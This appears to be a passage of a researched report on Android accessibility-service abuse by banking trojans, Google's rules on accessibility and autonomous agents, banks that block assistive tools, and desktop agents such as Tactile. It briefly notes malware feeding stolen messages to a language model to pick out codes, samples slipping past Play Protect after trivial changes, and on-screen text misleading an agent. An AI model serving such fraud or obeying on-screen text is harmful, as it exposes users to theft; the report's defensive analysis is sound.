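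Some malware uses AI without giving it access to the screen. *ArcticRAT Android Malware Hides Banking Data Theft* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that ArcticRAT sends stolen text messages to Grok, xAI's model, to pick out security codes. In the published accounts of PromptSpy, RatHat and ArcticRAT, no model plans and completes a bank transfer on its own. So far, criminals have used the models to replace fragile pieces of code, while the fraud follows the older pattern.

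### How to tell a malicious service from a legitimate one

Huang and colleagues could not distinguish malware from legitimate tools by the data and functions they request. The two also share some vocabulary. When a potential customer was confused by the names for Albiriox's live view of the accessibility tree, the malware's developers replied that "screen reader" was one of several interchangeable marketing terms for it.

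Antivirus programs also confuse the two. Every sample in Xu and colleagues' study had been labelled as malware by at least five antivirus engines, yet some that the researchers could test fully attacked no particular app. The researchers examined ten of these by hand and found that six were general utilities, such as file managers. This is a small sample, but it shows that an app flagged by several scanners is not necessarily malicious.

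MITRE ATT&CK suggests suspecting any service that watches many apps, as a way to separate malware from single-purpose assistive technology. This rule would work badly for screen readers, which need access to every app. MITRE ATT&CK also suggests that employers allow only services on an approved list. This is safer for the employer, but a blind employee then depends on someone adding the right screen reader.

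The source of an app is a better clue. The Austrian, Spanish and Taiwanese campaigns all used downloads from outside the official store. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's national computer security team, advises people to treat a request for accessibility access after such a download as a critical warning sign. This is good advice for most people, but some legitimate apps come from other stores or directly from their developers. Google's help page gives an app for disabled people as an example of when a user might need to lift Android's restriction on such downloads.

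Criminals have repeatedly spread Anatsa through apps on Google Play, Android's official store. Xu and colleagues point out that an app can pass the store's review and add malicious code later, through an update or a download. They expect malware to get past the review of the isAccessibilityTool label in the same way.

An app's explanation of why it needs access is weaker evidence, because a criminal can write anything. Intel 471, a security company, found a trojan disguised as a security app from the Polish bank mBank. Another trojan, Oblivion, copies the look of Android's accessibility settings, according to Zimperium's *Extended Rapid Response* (2026). An explanation is most useful when it is implausible, for example if a supermarket app's developer claims it needs to read a banking app's screen.

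An app's behaviour is the most reliable sign that it is malware. Honest developers have little reason to hide their app's icon, stop users from uninstalling it or close the settings page when users try to withdraw its access. Other behaviour is more ambiguous. A black screen can conceal a theft, but screen readers let blind people blank the display so that nobody else can read it. Password managers also type into other apps, and a family member may operate a relative's phone remotely to help.

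The malicious behaviour also appears only after the user has granted access, and some malware waits until it finds a targeted app or receives a message from its operators. Someone testing a malicious app before its release could therefore see nothing wrong with it. Xu and colleagues had to exclude 4,614 samples from their search for targeted apps because the criminals' servers no longer responded.

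Xu and colleagues also tested defences against 14 samples designed for Android 13. Four could not be installed on the test phone. Google's scanner, Play Protect, blocked eight of the other ten, but a trivial change to the samples' files let all eight through. The malware then kept all its abilities. When the researchers added their own version of Huang and colleagues' limits on data flow, the malware could no longer collect text from the screen, but it kept 6 of 13 abilities to navigate between screens.

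The usual advice to refuse accessibility access is not much use to disabled people, who have to grant it to some tool and may have to grant it again when they change tools. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* argues that malware poses a greater risk to people who already have accessibility services enabled, because the attacker no longer needs to persuade them to grant access. This seems overstated, since Android asks for consent to each service separately. Still, people who have approved the same warning several times may pay less attention to it.

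AI agents make it harder to identify trojans by their behaviour. A legitimate agent may read every app, send screen contents to a remote server and press buttons in a banking app while its user is doing something else. Until recently, a security company could treat that combination as strong evidence of a trojan. If the phone has an agent installed, investigators also need to know whether the user asked for the payment, which the accessibility API does not record.

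## Google's rules on which apps may use the accessibility service

Because the accessibility API does not record an app's purpose, Google asks developers what their apps are for and gives the most freedom to apps made for disabled people. In 2017 it tried to enforce this distinction by threatening to remove other apps from the Play Store, but it suspended the threat after about a month. By 2026 it had built a restriction into Android, though only for people who turn on a security mode.

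### The removal warnings of 2017

In November 2017 Google emailed developers whose apps used an accessibility service. 9to5Google published the copy sent to the developer of a battery-saving app. The email gave developers 30 days to explain to users how the service helped disabled people. Developers who could not do this had to stop using the service or withdraw the app. Otherwise, Google might remove the app from its store. Google also threatened to close the accounts of developers who repeatedly broke its rules.

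Google had tolerated other uses for years, and some popular apps depended on them. The password manager LastPass used its service to fill in logins in other apps, and Tasker used one to automate tasks on the phone. Google did not explain the change at first. According to Help Net Security's *Google will remove apps that misuse Android Accessibility Services from Google Play*, people assumed it was aimed at malware. This was plausible. SecurityWeek's *Google May Allow Innovative Use of Android Accessibility Service* points out that many of the malicious apps that got into the store used the service to gain administrator rights.

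Developers and users complained on Reddit, and Ramel (2017) collected some of their examples in *Google Reconsidering Accessibilty Crackdown for Android Apps*. Universal Copy let people copy text they could not select in other apps, such as YouTube video descriptions. An add-on for Smart Launcher, a replacement home screen, used the service to detect unread notifications. One developer thought the rule seemed reasonable until you considered how many apps needed the permission to work.

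In *Google's Extremely Shortsighted and Bizarre New Restrictions on Accessibility Services*, Weinstein (2017) objected that Google had not defined "disabilities" and was applying the wrong test, when it should judge apps by whether they behave honestly. Weinstein argued that if the API is too dangerous for ordinary apps, Google should withdraw it from all apps, because it makes no sense to expose disabled people in particular to the danger. If it is safe enough for disabled people, Weinstein added, any honest app should be able to use it.

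This argument leaves out the benefit people get for taking the risk. Many blind people cannot use a phone without a screen reader, whereas most people without a password manager can still type their passwords. The same risk can therefore be worth accepting for a screen reader but not for a password manager. Honesty is also hard to check in advance, since some malware does nothing harmful until after the store has reviewed it.

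A more technical complaint came from CommonsWare, which publishes guides for Android developers. Android 8 could detect swipes in four directions on a phone's fingerprint sensor. These swipes reveal nothing sensitive, but Google made them available only through the accessibility API. Developers who wanted to use them had to ask users to turn on an accessibility service, which involved showing them warnings, and under the new policy could not use them at all unless the app was for disabled people. CommonsWare's *AccessibilityServices, Play Store Bans, and API Design* accepts that it is easier for Google to approve apps with a legitimate need than to find every malicious one. But it recommends keeping harmless functions out of sensitive APIs, so that a ban on misuse does not block harmless uses too.

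In early December Google emailed developers to say that it had suspended the deadline and was "evaluating responsible and innovative uses of accessibility services" (Android Police, 2017). It invited them to explain how their apps benefited users. Meanwhile, developers whose apps used the service for anything other than accessibility had to tell users why the app needed each capability. Android's own warning described only what the service could do.

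SiliconANGLE's *Google delays crackdown on Android accessibility apps* (2017) noted that Google had postponed the crackdown rather than cancelled it. But in March 2026, heise's *Android 17* found no sign that Google had ever carried out the original threat, and described Google's enforcement up to then as rather half-hearted.

### The accessibility tool label

Google tried again in 2021 with a less drastic rule. It created a separate category for apps that support disabled people but let other apps keep using the API. A developer claims this status by setting the isAccessibilityTool label in the service's metadata, a file that describes the service to Android. The category includes screen readers, braille systems, and switch and voice controls for people with motor impairments. Tools for people with cognitive or multiple disabilities can also qualify. The category excludes antivirus software,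 automation tools, assistants, monitoring apps, cleaners, password managers and launchers.

XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service* gives 15 October 2021 as the starting date, while Google's current page gives 3 November. XDA Developers thought Google was in a better position than in 2017 because it now recommended alternatives for many features that developers had built with the accessibility API. Password managers, for example, could use the autofill system introduced in Android 8. Under Google's policy, developers should use a narrower API where one is enough. XDA Developers still expected some developers to remove innovative features.

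Accessibility tools and other apps both need Google's approval to use the accessibility API. The developer of an accessibility tool has to describe a core feature that needs the API, say who the app's users are and which disabilities it serves, and supply a video of the service in use. The developer of any other app has to say why it needs the API and what personal data it collects or shares through it.

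Apps that are not accessibility tools must also show users a separate explanation and get their consent before using the service. The explanation must appear during normal use of the app, not only in a privacy policy, and cannot be combined with other notices about data. In 2021, the accessibility tool label mainly spared developers this consent step, but Google has since made much more depend on it.

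### Limits on apps from outside the store

Store policies do not bind criminals who send people a download link by text message. Android 13, released in 2022, addressed this with "restricted settings", which block users from switching on the accessibility service of an app they installed from a downloaded file. Users can lift the block on the app's information page, but they have to know where to look.

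In *Favourite accessibility apps*, a discussion on the forum of the open-source app store F-Droid, one participant predicted that the block would stop some malware but "will definitely break some apps designed for disabled people". That is too strong, because users can lift the block, but someone who needs the app to operate the phone may have trouble reaching the menu without it.

Criminals got round the block by making one app install another through the method app stores use, so Android 13 did not recognise the second app as a downloaded file. Android 15 replaced restricted settings with Enhanced Confirmation Mode, which can also check a list of trusted apps and installers stored on the phone.

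Some criminals phone their victims and talk them through giving an app accessibility access. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* (2025) describes a defence that stops people from granting this access during a call with someone who is not in their contacts. The defence works wherever the app came from and whatever its developer says it is for. It could occasionally block a disabled person from setting up a tool while a support worker helps them from an unknown number, but they can finish the setup after the call.

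### The ban on autonomous use

In October 2025 Google announced that apps may not use the accessibility API to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute" actions. The rule took effect on 28 January 2026. Google's *Preview* describes it as a clarification of existing rules and justifies it by saying that an autonomous app could change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls, or deceive users by acting in other apps without their knowledge or consent.

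Google still allows automation that follows a fixed script written by a person, in which a given trigger always leads to the same action. The automation must also have a narrow purpose that users clearly understand. For example, someone could use Tasker to open the electricity company's app on the first of each month and press "Pay". The rules do not allow an AI agent that is told "pay my electricity bill" and works out the steps itself.

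This rule separates apps by how predictable they are, which is not quite the same as how safe they are. If the bill rose from £84 to £840, the script would pay it anyway unless its author had included a check, while an agent might notice and ask the user. Banking trojans also made fraudulent transfers with fixed scripts for years before any of them used a language model. But a person can read a script in advance and see every button it will press, which isn't possible with an agent. Text on the screen may also mislead an agent.

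An agent that pays a bill at a user's request would be hard to defend under this wording. Its developer could say that the user initiated the payment, so the app did not "initiate, plan, and execute" it alone. But the policy contrasts such apps with fixed scripts, and the agent still plans the steps, which a script does not do. The requirement of a narrow purpose is another obstacle for a general agent, which is useful because it can handle tasks its developer did not foresee.

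Google's ban on autonomous functions exempts verified accessibility tools if the function serves their core purpose of assisting disabled people. The policy text in Google's preview states the ban without this exception, which appears in the more detailed help page for developers. A developer who read only the policy text might give up on a product that Google allows.

### Advanced Protection Mode

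Advanced Protection Mode is an optional Android setting that turns on a set of defences at once, giving up some functions for stronger security. Google introduced it with Android 16 in 2025 for people at high risk of attack, such as journalists and elected officials, and for anyone else who wants more protection.

In February 2026 a test version of Android showed that Google was adding a limit on accessibility services to Advanced Protection Mode. Android Authority's *Android's Advanced Protection Mode now targets your favorite customization, automation apps* (2026) describes the effect on dynamicSpot, an app that imitates the iPhone's pop-up notifications. Users could give dynamicSpot accessibility access as usual unless the mode was on, in which case the app was greyed out in the settings and tapping it showed the message "Restricted by Advanced Protection". If an app without the label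 already had access, Android took it away.

The limit reached the second beta of Android 17 in March. For *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps that misuse accessibility*, Android Authority tested dynamicSpot on two phones with the mode switched on. A Pixel 9a running the beta blocked the app from using the accessibility service, but a Pixel 10 Pro running stable Android 16 still allowed it. Android Authority thought the tradeoff was fair for people who need strong protection.

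Google kept the restriction in the stable release. In *6 ways Advanced Protection on Android keeps you safe*, Lee (2026), a product manager at Google, lists it among the features available on all Android 17 devices and writes that abuse of the accessibility API remains a primary route for fraud and scams. Google intends the restriction to prevent this abuse while preserving assistive technology.

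Until December 2026, users had to accept most of the mode's protections together. *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026) then announced that USB port protection and a block on automatic reconnection to some Wi-Fi networks would become optional. It announced no such change to the accessibility restriction, so users still can't exempt one trusted app while keeping the rest of the mode.

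The same update lets users pause the mode for three hours, after which it turns back on automatically. Keverenge (2026), in *Android 17 now lets you customize Advanced Protection and pause it*, gives the example of installing an app from outside the Play Store, which used to require turning the mode off and remembering to turn it on again. A pause is useful for a single task like that, but it does not help someone who needs an unlabelled app all day.

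### Four apps under the rules

The table applies these rules to four apps from the Play Store. The assistant in the third row is for the general public, but some of its users have motor impairments and find speaking easier than tapping. The developer of the agent in the fourth row designed it specifically for people with motor impairments.

| App | May it carry the label? | What the Play Store allows | Under Advanced Protection Mode on Android 17 |
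|---|---|---|---|
| Screen reader | Yes | Use of the API after the developer completes the declaration, with no separate consent screen. Autonomous functions only if they serve disabled users | Keeps its access |
| Password manager | No | Use of the API with a declaration, an explanation and the user's consent | Loses its access, but can still fill in passwords through Android's autofill system where apps support it |
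| General voice assistant | No | The same as for the password manager. It may carry out fixed commands but may not plan its own actions | Loses its access, and any function that depends on it stops |
| AI agent for people with motor impairments | Yes, if this is its main purpose | Use of the API, including planning and carrying out actions for these users | Keeps its access if Google has verified it as an accessibility tool |

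Suppose a woman with a motor impairment tells the general assistant to pay her electricity bill. Google's rules don't allow the assistant to use the accessibility API to work out which buttons to press, but they do allow the specialised agent to use it for the same request. The two apps could use the same language model and press the same buttons to meet the same need, but their developers built them for different users.

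Google makes this distinction because developers of accessibility tools usually study the difficulties people with particular disabilities have with their devices, and design for those. It expects an app's store description to make immediately clear who the users are and how the app helps them. This research could matter a great deal for an agent. Someone who cannot quickly reach a "Stop" button may need longer to cancel a payment, and someone with impaired speech may need the agent to repeat the amount before it acts. But the rule requires neither feature, and a general assistant could offer both and still not qualify.

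The label that gives the specialised agent its freedom also exempts its developer from showing users the separate explanation of what data the agent collects and where it sends it. The purpose of a screen reader that speaks text aloud on the phone is fairly obvious, but an agent may send the contents of a banking app to a language model on a remote server, which users would not necessarily guess. Google's other policies on user data still apply to the agent, but its users would benefit from the explanation at least as much as a password manager's customers do.

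### What the rules do against malware

The store's policy gives Google grounds to reject an app or suspend its developer, so it is most useful against careless or pushy companies that want to stay in the store. Criminals who spread malware through fake stores and text messages don't need to fill in the declaration.

Advanced Protection Mode goes further because the phone enforces it. According to Google's *Improve device security with Advanced Protection for Android*, the mode also blocks the installation of apps from unknown sources, so a fake supermarket app from a text message could not be installed. Malware that arrived through the Play Store without the label still could not get accessibility access, and most banking malware of the past decade would be of little use without it.

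The mode's main weakness is that people have to turn it on. Someone who believes a text message about a prize from a petrol company has probably not already given up some of the phone's functions for security. A criminal could also persuade a victim to switch the mode off, although Android then asks for a fingerprint, face or PIN, which gives the victim another chance to stop.

For everyone else, Google relies partly on detecting bad behaviour. *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes new warnings about apps that use accessibility access to keep almost invisible content on the screen, which could enable tapjacking. Google also planned to watch for apps on Android 17 that hide their icons and then start in the background, or that abuse accessibility permissions, starting in the second half of 2026. This approach is closer to what Weinstein asked for in 2017, because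 Google judges an app by what it does, and it also covers phones whose owners have never heard of Advanced Protection Mode. However, Google can react only after an app has begun to misbehave, and a trojan that controls a banking app can do a lot of damage in a few minutes.

### How Google checks the label

In its May 2026 security announcement, Google said it would remove access from apps "not labeled as accessibility tools". By October, Lee was writing about "verified" applications, and the help page for Advanced Protection Mode uses the same word. Any developer can put the label in an app's metadata, but verification requires someone to check that the label is true.

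The published checks on Play Store apps are the declaration and the video, after which Google decides whether to approve the app. A developer who makes a false declaration may have the app removed from the store or lose their whole account. A video can show that an app has a feature for disabled people, but not that it does nothing else, and it cannot rule out the malicious updates that Xu and colleagues warned about.

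The help page does not explain how a phone recognises a verified tool. If Android only reads the label, a criminal could add it to malware distributed outside the store. The mode's block on unknown sources should stop new installations of such malware. However, the help page mentions only blocking installations and updates, so a malicious app already on the phone might keep its access.

Developers also have more to gain from falsely labelling an app as an accessibility tool. In 2021 the label let an app skip the consent screen. It now also lets the app read parts of other apps that their developers have marked as sensitive. The 2026 rules further allow labelled apps to act autonomously and keep their access under Advanced Protection Mode. These benefits give criminals more reason to imitate accessibility tools and give the makers of ordinary AI agents a reason to describe their products as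 tools for disabled people. If Google responds with stricter reviews, small developers of real assistive technology will have to spend more time proving what their apps are for.

### Disabled people who use other apps

Many disabled people use apps that do not qualify for the label. SecurityWeek mentioned this problem in 2017, giving the example of Tasker, which some disabled people use even though its developer did not design it for them. A person whose hands tire quickly might set up a rule that replaces ten taps with one. Google's policy allows the rule, but if it uses the accessibility API, it stops working when the person turns on Advanced Protection Mode.

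Password managers are a similarly difficult case because they help people who find it hard to remember or type long passwords. Android's autofill system can replace much of what these apps did through the accessibility API, so they lose less under Google's rules than automation apps do.

Google introduced the label in 2021, so a tool for disabled people probably lacks it if the developer has not updated the tool since then. Under Advanced Protection Mode, Android would treat that tool like any other unlabelled app. The mode also blocks updates to apps that the user installed from unknown sources, which could leave someone with an old version of a tool they depend on.

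Losing access suddenly can be worse than never having had it. If a person who operates the phone mainly through an unlabelled app turns on the mode, Android revokes the access they would need to turn it off again. Google could reduce this risk by listing the affected services before the mode starts and letting the user keep one after a clear warning. Criminals could try to exploit such an exception, but the user could choose it before any attack began, when nobody was rushing them.

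Some of the people Google designed the mode for have the most to lose from this choice. A journalist with a motor impairment may face targeted spyware and also rely on an automation app to do their job, but at present they have to give up either the app or the mode. Since December 2026 employers have been able to turn on the mode for the phones they manage, so an employer may make this choice for a disabled employee.

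## Banking apps that block accessibility services

Google's strictest limit on accessibility services protects only people who turn on Advanced Protection Mode, so banks have to assume that some customers' phones contain a trojan. Many have built defences into their apps. A banking app can refuse to run while an unrecognised accessibility service is enabled, or it can hide the most sensitive parts of the screen from some services. Either can stop a thief, but it can also lock out a disabled customer whose assistive technology the bank or Google has not recognised.

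### How an app can defend itself

Android lets an app see which accessibility services are enabled and which apps they belong to. A banking app can check these against a list of approved services, or follow a rule, such as rejecting services from outside the official app stores. According to *Virtualization-based Penetration Testing Study for Detecting Accessibility Abuse Vulnerabilities in Banking Apps*, banking apps that detect a malicious service typically warn the customer or stop working. The researchers also simulated malware that disables such checks, and 36 of the 83 Asian banking apps they tested were vulnerable, including six of the eight from Singapore.

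Checking for accessibility services works on old versions of Android, and each bank can set its own rules. But the check also locks out customers who only want to see a balance, and it reveals to the app that someone uses a screen reader and is therefore probably disabled. *Online Banking & App Security*, a help page from the Singaporean bank OCBC, says that the bank's check runs on the phone and sends nothing to the bank.

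The other, more selective defence is a property called accessibilityDataSensitive, which lets a developer block services that lack the isAccessibilityTool label from accessing a password field or a "Pay" button. Android also hides the element's events from these services, according to *isSensitiveData*, a developer reference page from Composables.

Google presented this property in 2025 as a new defence in Android 16, but Microsoft's *View.IsAccessibilityDataSensitive Property* dates it to Android 14. Rahman (2026) describes the attacks that the Android 14 version was meant to reduce, such as stealing a code from an authenticator app or pressing the button that transfers money. Manuel and Clifford (2025) explain in *Enhancing Android security* that Android has since started treating parts of an app as sensitive where the developer has already turned on an older protection against tapjacking.

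Suppose a bank marks the page where a customer confirms an £84 electricity payment. A screen reader with the label can still read the amount and press "Pay", but a password manager or a general AI agent can do neither. No one has to turn off any of these tools. Manuel and Clifford quote an engineer at Revolut, a financial app, who says the company had built its own protection against accessibility malware and can now gradually replace it.

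Marking content still works only if the label is true. Manuel and Clifford say that Google Play rejects apps that use the label falsely and that Play Protect blocks them on phones. But Google has to detect the false label first, and Xu and colleagues had little trouble getting malware past Play Protect. Some bank customers also have phones too old to support the property, so banks have a reason to keep their own checks.

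### What regulators asked banks to do

OCBC introduced its check in August 2023. Customers complained that it flagged legitimate apps. OCBC advised reinstalling the apps from an official store, but most of the customers quoted in ZDNET's *This bank's new app security feature irks customers* said that this did not help. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2023), the country's financial regulator, backed the bank, saying that security measures would bring some inconvenience but were necessary to maintain confidence in digital banking.

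Singapore's other major retail banks followed. According to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Major retail banks in Singapore have enhanced their security measures* (2023), each bank designed its own measures, which made it harder for scammers to defeat every bank's protection at once. An app might block the customer, or the bank might phone before a suspicious payment. A disabled customer's tool may therefore work with one bank but not another.

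KPMG's *Defending Digital Finance* (2024) reports that the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking regulator, told banks in late 2023 to review their apps' security and manage the risks from known malware and from apps installed outside official stores. KPMG, a consultancy that sells such reviews, tested 122 Hong Kong banking apps in February 2024. Only ten detected possible abuse of accessibility services, and none refused to run because of apps from unofficial sources.

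Ren's *Major Hong Kong banks to roll out additional anti-malware measures* dates the start of the banks' new measures to late February. finews.asia's *Hong Kong Banks Need to Get Serious about Malware* said it sounded as if the HKMA and the police had "put a gun to the head" of most retail banks. In these accounts, though, neither city's regulator told banks to reject every accessibility service. The banks decided how broad to make their checks, and their choices varied.

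### What the apps check

HSBC's *Customer frequently asked questions* describes the broadest check, in which the bank's Singapore app closes if it detects accessibility permissions. HSBC's *Protect your Android device from malware* describes a narrower rule for the Hong Kong app, covering only apps from outside the phone's official stores. Standard Chartered's *New safety measure for Android and Huawei devices* describes a similar rule, in force in Hong Kong since 28 April 2024.

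| App | What blocks the customer | What the bank tells the customer to do |
|---|---|---|
| OCBC, Singapore | An app from outside the official stores that has accessibility access | Uninstall the app, or turn off its accessibility access |
| HSBC, Singapore | Accessibility permissions | Turn them off for all apps, reset the keyboard to the default and, on some devices, turn off TalkBack |
| HSBC, Hong Kong | An app from outside the official stores with permissions such as full control of the device | Delete the app, or turn off its accessibility access |
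| Standard Chartered, Hong Kong | An app from outside trusted stores with "excessive" accessibility permission | Uninstall the app, or turn off accessibility services |

OCBC and both HSBC apps have other triggers too. For example, OCBC and HSBC Hong Kong block phones with developer tools turned on.

Three of these four banking apps allow another app to have accessibility access if it came from a recognised store. This rule targets the route that most of the known campaigns used, and doesn't affect screen readers that came with the phone or from Google Play. It does not help people who get their assistive technology from its developer's website or from F-Droid, which neither OCBC nor Standard Chartered includes in its list of stores.

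OCBC lets customers keep an app they trust if they turn off its accessibility access, and DBS offers the same choice to business customers in Hong Kong. This is a reasonable compromise for a shopping app that never needed the access, but not for a screen reader, which cannot read the screen without it.

Some banks outside the two cities give broader advice. In *How to Turn Off Accessibility Mode*, Bangkok Bank suggests that customers turn the feature off to prevent data theft, while explaining that it is mainly meant to help disabled people use their phones.

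### What happened to fraud

Malware cases in Singapore fell after the banks introduced their checks, but the published figures don't show how much the checks contributed. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024* attributes the notable drop largely to several measures by the government, banks and telephone companies.

Losses from malware scams rose to S$129.1 million in 2024. Almost all of this came from one victim, who lost about S$125 million in cryptocurrency, according to Daily Excelsior's *Singapore lost SGD 1.1 billion to scams in 2024* (2025). The other malware cases therefore cost roughly S$4 million in total.

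The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* reports a significant fall in malware losses. They were no longer among the five largest categories, the smallest of which was S$35.3 million, so they were below that figure and far below the 2024 total. But without one huge case, the 2024 total would have been S$4 million, and losses in 2025 could have been higher than that.

The checks also have no effect on the most common kind of scam, in which a scammer deceives victims into making the transfers themselves. This kind made up 81.8% of reported cases in 2025. The scammer doesn't need an accessibility service, so the banking app has no suspicious service to detect.

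Hong Kong reported a more impressive result, but from a different policy. HKMA (2024) asked card issuers to have customers with banking apps approve online card payments on their registered phone by default, instead of using codes sent by text message, which malware had been intercepting. HKMA (2025) reports that fraud rates fell by nearly 80% at banks that made the change. This supports moving approval into the app, but it is not evidence for blocking accessibility services. A criminal who already controls the registered phone may be able to approve the payment there.

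The change also makes being locked out of the app more disruptive. A customer who cannot open it may be unable to approve a card payment on a shopping website. One HSBC customer, commenting on the Singaporean blog post *PSA* (MileLion, 2023), complained that even transfers from a desktop computer required a code from the app.

### Disabled customers who lose access

The clearest evidence of a lockout comes from HSBC, which tells customers in Singapore that they may need to switch off the TalkBack screen reader before opening its app. A blind customer who does this can no longer hear what is in the app. HSBC acknowledges that screen readers play a crucial role in inclusion, apologises for possible frustration and offers help by telephone or at a branch, but its FAQ includes no exception for people who need a screen reader.

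MileLion reports that in November 2023 the app closed without an error message for the first customers affected by the check, and that its Google Play rating fell to 1.4 stars. Most of the people who complained under the post used ordinary tools such as password managers, replacement home screens and Microsoft's Link to Windows. To get past the check, one had to turn off a Microsoft security service that scanned links and downloads, which left the phone less protected against malware. Another turned accessibility services off each time they used the app, and wondered how disabled people coped.

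Halim Sahin, a bank customer in Germany, used BRLTTY, a program that sends the contents of the screen to a braille display. Sahin reported that while BRLTTY was running, neither it nor TalkBack could read the bank's app for approving payments. Lecky (2024), in *brltty blocks banking tan apps in android*, replied that some banking apps do not work when they detect accessibility services, and that BRLTTY's developers could not fix this. Sahin (2024), in *brltty blocks banking tan apps in android*, concluded that most German banking apps accept only TalkBack and stop sending accessibility events when they detect another service.

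This is one user's account on a mailing list. The user named no banks, nobody in the exchange tested the explanation, and BRLTTY's maintainer, Dave Mielke, used another bank's app without trouble. If Sahin is right, though, the app goes silent instead of visibly refusing to run, so a blind customer may not be able to tell whether a security measure or a fault is the cause.

BRLTTY also shows why where an app comes from is an unreliable test. While the app was suspended from Google Play, Mielke updated the copy on the project's website, then announced the app's return to the store on 22 November (Mielke, 2024, *brltty removed from play store?*). A braille user who installed the website copy would have fallen under the rules of OCBC, HSBC Hong Kong and Standard Chartered, although nobody in the exchange reports that this happened.

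Nobody appears to have counted the disabled customers whom these checks have locked out, or run a user study devoted to them. In The Straits Times (2024), Aaron Ng Yi Kai, a lecturer at the Singapore Institute of Technology, described interviews that students there conducted with 12 visually impaired Singaporeans. The main barriers he reported were text-message codes that expired before a screen reader reached them, apps without a high-contrast display, and the price of newer phones. Some participants used Android phones almost ten years old. He did not mention blocked accessibility services, which might mean that the problem is rare or that the students did not ask about it.

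*Banking and the visually impaired*, from the Singapore Association of the Visually Handicapped, describes reports that banks had prevented visually impaired people from opening accounts or getting bank cards. The Monetary Authority of Singapore reminded local banks to consider these customers' needs, but neither its 2023 statement on OCBC's check nor the banks' joint announcement mentions disabled customers. Both refer to "inconvenience", which understates the effect of losing the use of a screen reader.

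In-app approval could solve the problem of expiring text messages for blind customers who can open the app. O'Connor (2026) argues in *The customer authentication gap banks can't afford to ignore* that extra login steps have made access harder for many disabled customers, and that the fix is simpler than it appears.

### What accessibility law requires

The European Accessibility Act, an EU directive that has applied since 28 June 2025, covers banking services for consumers. It requires banking apps, identification methods, security features and payment services to be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. "Robust" includes working with assistive technology.

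The directive has no general exception for security. It lists security features among the things a bank must make accessible, so a bank can't avoid the requirement just by calling a check a security measure. The directive allows exceptions where compliance would fundamentally alter the service or impose a disproportionate burden, but the bank has to document its reasons. A bank might argue that it cannot assess every unknown accessibility service. That argument would be much weaker for TalkBack, which is on millions of phones and is accepted by other banks.

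EN 301 549, the European technical standard for accessible software, prohibits software from disrupting a platform's documented accessibility features unless the user asks it to. Telling a customer to turn off a screen reader is hard to reconcile with this requirement.

But EU payment rules also require payment companies to look for signs of malware when customers log in or approve payments. They don't require blocking accessibility services, so a bank can comply with both sets of rules by checking for malware without blocking assistive technology. No court appears to have decided how far a bank must go to recognise an unusual tool. Sahin complained before the directive applied, and contracts signed before June 2025 may continue unchanged for up to five years.

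The law is weaker in Singapore. According to the Straits Times article, the government encourages private companies to make digital services accessible but does not regulate them. Hong Kong's Disability Discrimination Ordinance covers banking, with an exception for unjustifiable hardship. The city's Digital Policy Office also advises developers to make sure apps do not clash with "prevailing screen readers". That presumably includes TalkBack, but BRLTTY might be too obscure to count.

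### If agents make accessibility services common

Banks' likely response to AI agents has to be inferred from how they have treated malware and ordinary apps. They may tighten their checks. Agents would lead many more people to enable accessibility services, which *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* links to a greater risk from malware. Banks also have a new reason to object, because an agent can make a payment by mistake and leave the bank to deal with the complaint. Chinese apps have already blocked a phone with a built-in agent.

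Banks also have a commercial reason to adopt better checks. A bank whose app closes whenever it detects an accessibility service loses few customers while only a small minority use one. If millions of people leave a service running for an agent, the same rule would lose the bank many more. The complaints about HSBC's Singapore app came largely from people who wanted to keep a password manager or a home screen, and agent users would probably complain at least as loudly. Blind customers could benefit if banks responded by replacing blanket bans with rules like the one HSBC uses in Hong Kong.

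The cheapest option for a bank is probably to admit only services with Google's label, which the accessibilityDataSensitive property already makes easy. This would serve most screen reader users better than a blanket ban. However, someone with a motor impairment who pays bills through a general agent could not reach the "Pay" button, nor could anyone whose braille software lacked the label. Banks could reduce this harm by publishing a list of accepted services and letting customers request approval for other tools. While a request is pending, they would also need to offer another way to approve payments, because a customer locked out of the app may have bills due.

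## Tactile and other desktop agents that work through accessibility interfaces

How much banks and operating system makers will have to adapt to agents depends partly on how much agents need the accessibility tree. Much of the evidence comes from desktop agents that use the tree, screenshots or both. The tree often helps and can save money, but some recent agents do very well with screenshots alone.

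### How Tactile presses a button

Tactile is a set of tools that existing agents, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, can call to read the screen and operate other programs. Liu and colleagues released it in July 2026. It works best on macOS and has early support for Windows.

When the agent requests the screen's contents, Tactile starts with the accessibility tree. If an element has no useful name, Tactile can use text recognition to read the label from an image of the screen. Where neither method is enough, as in a video editor's timeline, the agent has to work from the image itself. Tactile merges results for the same target, so if text recognition finds "Send" inside a button from the tree, the two become one entry. The agent receives a ranked list of possible targets, each labelled with where the information came from.

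Once the agent has chosen a target, Tactile looks for a named action. If the tree lists a press action for the button, Tactile requests that action, so the agent doesn't need to work out where the button is. If only text recognition found the target, Tactile clicks the middle of the text.

Tactile then rereads the screen for a change, such as a ticked checkbox or a closed window. The check matters because some apps list actions that don't reliably work, and others give no sign that anything happened. In those cases Tactile records the result as weakly confirmed. An agent paying the £84 electricity bill could otherwise mistake a missing response for a failure and pay twice.

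In one recorded task, an agent scheduled a Zoom meeting for a Friday evening. The opening screen had 52 possible targets, but with the date picker open there were 468 elements. Each reading took between 0.24 and 0.85 seconds. Tactile shortens long lists to reduce the text the model has to process, but this can remove an element the agent needs later.

### What the evaluation found

Liu and colleagues tested Codex with and without Tactile on Mac tasks, with a limit of 100 steps per task. Tactile raised the share of completed tasks from 41.1% to 50.0%. On tasks where the important controls had useful accessibility information, the share rose from 45.2% to 55.3%. On the other tasks, it rose from 27.8% to 33.3%.

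The larger gain on well-labelled apps suggests that the accessibility tree helped. But Tactile also adds text recognition and checks after each action, and the test did not measure how much each of the three contributed to the gain of nine percentage points.

The researchers also tried four agents on 96 tasks. Success rose from 38.5% to 50.0% for Codex, from 33.3% to 43.8% for Claude Code, from 33.3% to 40.6% for OpenCode, and from 41.7% to 43.8% for Goose. The second figure for each agent is an upper bound, because the researchers took the best result for each task from three settings, one of which did not use Tactile. The combined score therefore could not be lower than the score without Tactile. Even a useless tool might appear to help, because an agent's results vary between runs and each agent had three chances instead of one.

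### The tree compared with screenshots

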